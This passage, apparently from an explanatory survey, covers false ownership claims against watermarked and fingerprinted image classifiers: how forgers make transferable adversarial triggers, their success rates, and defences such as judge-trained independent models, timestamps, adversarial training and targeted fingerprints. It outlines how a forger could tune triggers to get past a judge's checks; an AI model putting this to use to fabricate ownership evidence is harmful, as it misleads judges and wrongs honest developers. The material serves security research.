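| Triggers hidden by an encoder | untargeted | 94.3% (100%) | 72.6% (100%) | 68.4% (56%) |

The forged claims passed in all but two cases, where the threshold was 100%. Those two also passed when the researchers used the average threshold instead. The EWE result for Rekognition means little, because its 2% threshold shows that the genuine watermark had almost disappeared from real copies.

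On ImageNet, the targeted forgery matched more often than the untargeted one, even though targeted errors usually transfer poorly. A forger has to register a label for each image even after an untargeted attack, and the image counts as a match only if the accused model outputs that label. The targeted attack pushed all of the forger's models towards the same label, which made agreement more likely. The task also had only ten classes, which limited the number of possible wrong labels.

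Forgery takes little computation, at least on small images. For CIFAR-10, training ten extra models and making the triggers took a little over three hours on one graphics processor. Even a forger's model with only 75% accuracy could support claims against a model with 86.3% accuracy at the average threshold.

With frontier stitching, a forger doesn't need to run an attack. The registered labels are supposed to be correct, so the forger can register ordinary images with their true labels, and any accurate model will match them. A judge would have to check that the key contains inputs that other models get wrong.

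### Testing the claim on innocent models

The most direct defence against false claims is for the judge to train several independent models and run the triggers on them. If the triggers also identify these models as stolen, the judge should reject the claim. This test easily catches forged examples that transfer widely. On CIFAR-10, the forged fingerprints matched 94.3% of the time on a model the forger had never seen, while genuine conferrable examples matched independent models at most 28% of the time.

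This check needs timestamps. Without them, a forger can attack the accused model directly, using the same kind of objective as for conferrable examples, and find examples that fool it but not other models. These would pass the judge's test. An early commitment prevents this because the forger has to choose the examples before the accused model exists, and so must rely on transfer. The judge still needs independent models to catch forgeries that rely on transfer, which a commitment alone would miss.

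The protection also depends on honest developers registering their own models, since otherwise they may be unable to show that their models predate the claim. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a registered timestamp. A forger might also make repeated claims to learn how the judge's models behave, then adjust the triggers to get past them. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of claims or making each one expensive.

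### Controlling how the triggers are made

A claimant could instead prove cryptographically that they followed the approved procedure for making triggers, but for most watermarks this wouldn't prevent false claims. The procedure lets the owner choose the starting images, so a forger can choose adversarial examples and then follow every later step honestly. A fingerprint is computed from the model by a fixed calculation, so a proof could work in principle. But it would also have to cover the model's training, or the forger could manipulate the model. Liu and colleagues think proving the training would take far too much computation.

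The judge could also generate the triggers. For a watermark, the judge would have to do this every time an owner trains a model, even though most models never end up in a dispute. With a fingerprint, the owner can register just the model, and the judge can make the fingerprint if a dispute arises. A forger then can't choose the examples, although an honest fingerprint can still match an innocent model by accident.

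Developers can also make false claims harder with adversarial training. In one CIFAR-10 test, it lowered the forged match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The lower match rate is still slightly above the average threshold of 29% for Adi and colleagues' watermark. A forger could also use larger perturbations, though a judge would notice these more easily.

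### Targeted fingerprints

*FIT-Print* (2025) tests false-claim attacks on three existing fingerprinting methods that compare how models respond to chosen inputs. After the attacks, independent models appeared about as similar to the forger's model as real copies did, or more similar.

It proposes a targeted fingerprint as a remedy. An untargeted fingerprint test compares the suspect's outputs with those of the claimant's model, so inputs on which most models behave alike can produce a false match. A targeted test compares the suspect's outputs with a reference chosen in advance, and the owner optimises the inputs until the protected model produces that reference. "Targeted" here describes what the test compares, whereas for an adversarial example it describes the class the attacker wants. IPGuard's comparisons used targeted adversarial examples, but its test checks only whether two models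 give the same labels.

A fixed reference should make forgery harder, because a forger needs other models to produce a particular set of outputs and not just agree with each other, but it can't rule forgery out. EWE also requires a fixed target label, and Liu and colleagues' forged triggers produced that label 69.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on ImageNet. A long reference with many different outputs would be a stricter test than one repeated label, especially if the claimant couldn't choose it freely. A forger with free choice could try several references and register whichever transferred best.

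How easily a forger can succeed also depends on what data they have. Liu and colleagues assumed that the forger had data similar to the accused model's training data, which is realistic for common objects and faces. They did not test models trained on rare or private data, which would make it harder for a forger to train the substitute models that make the examples transfer.
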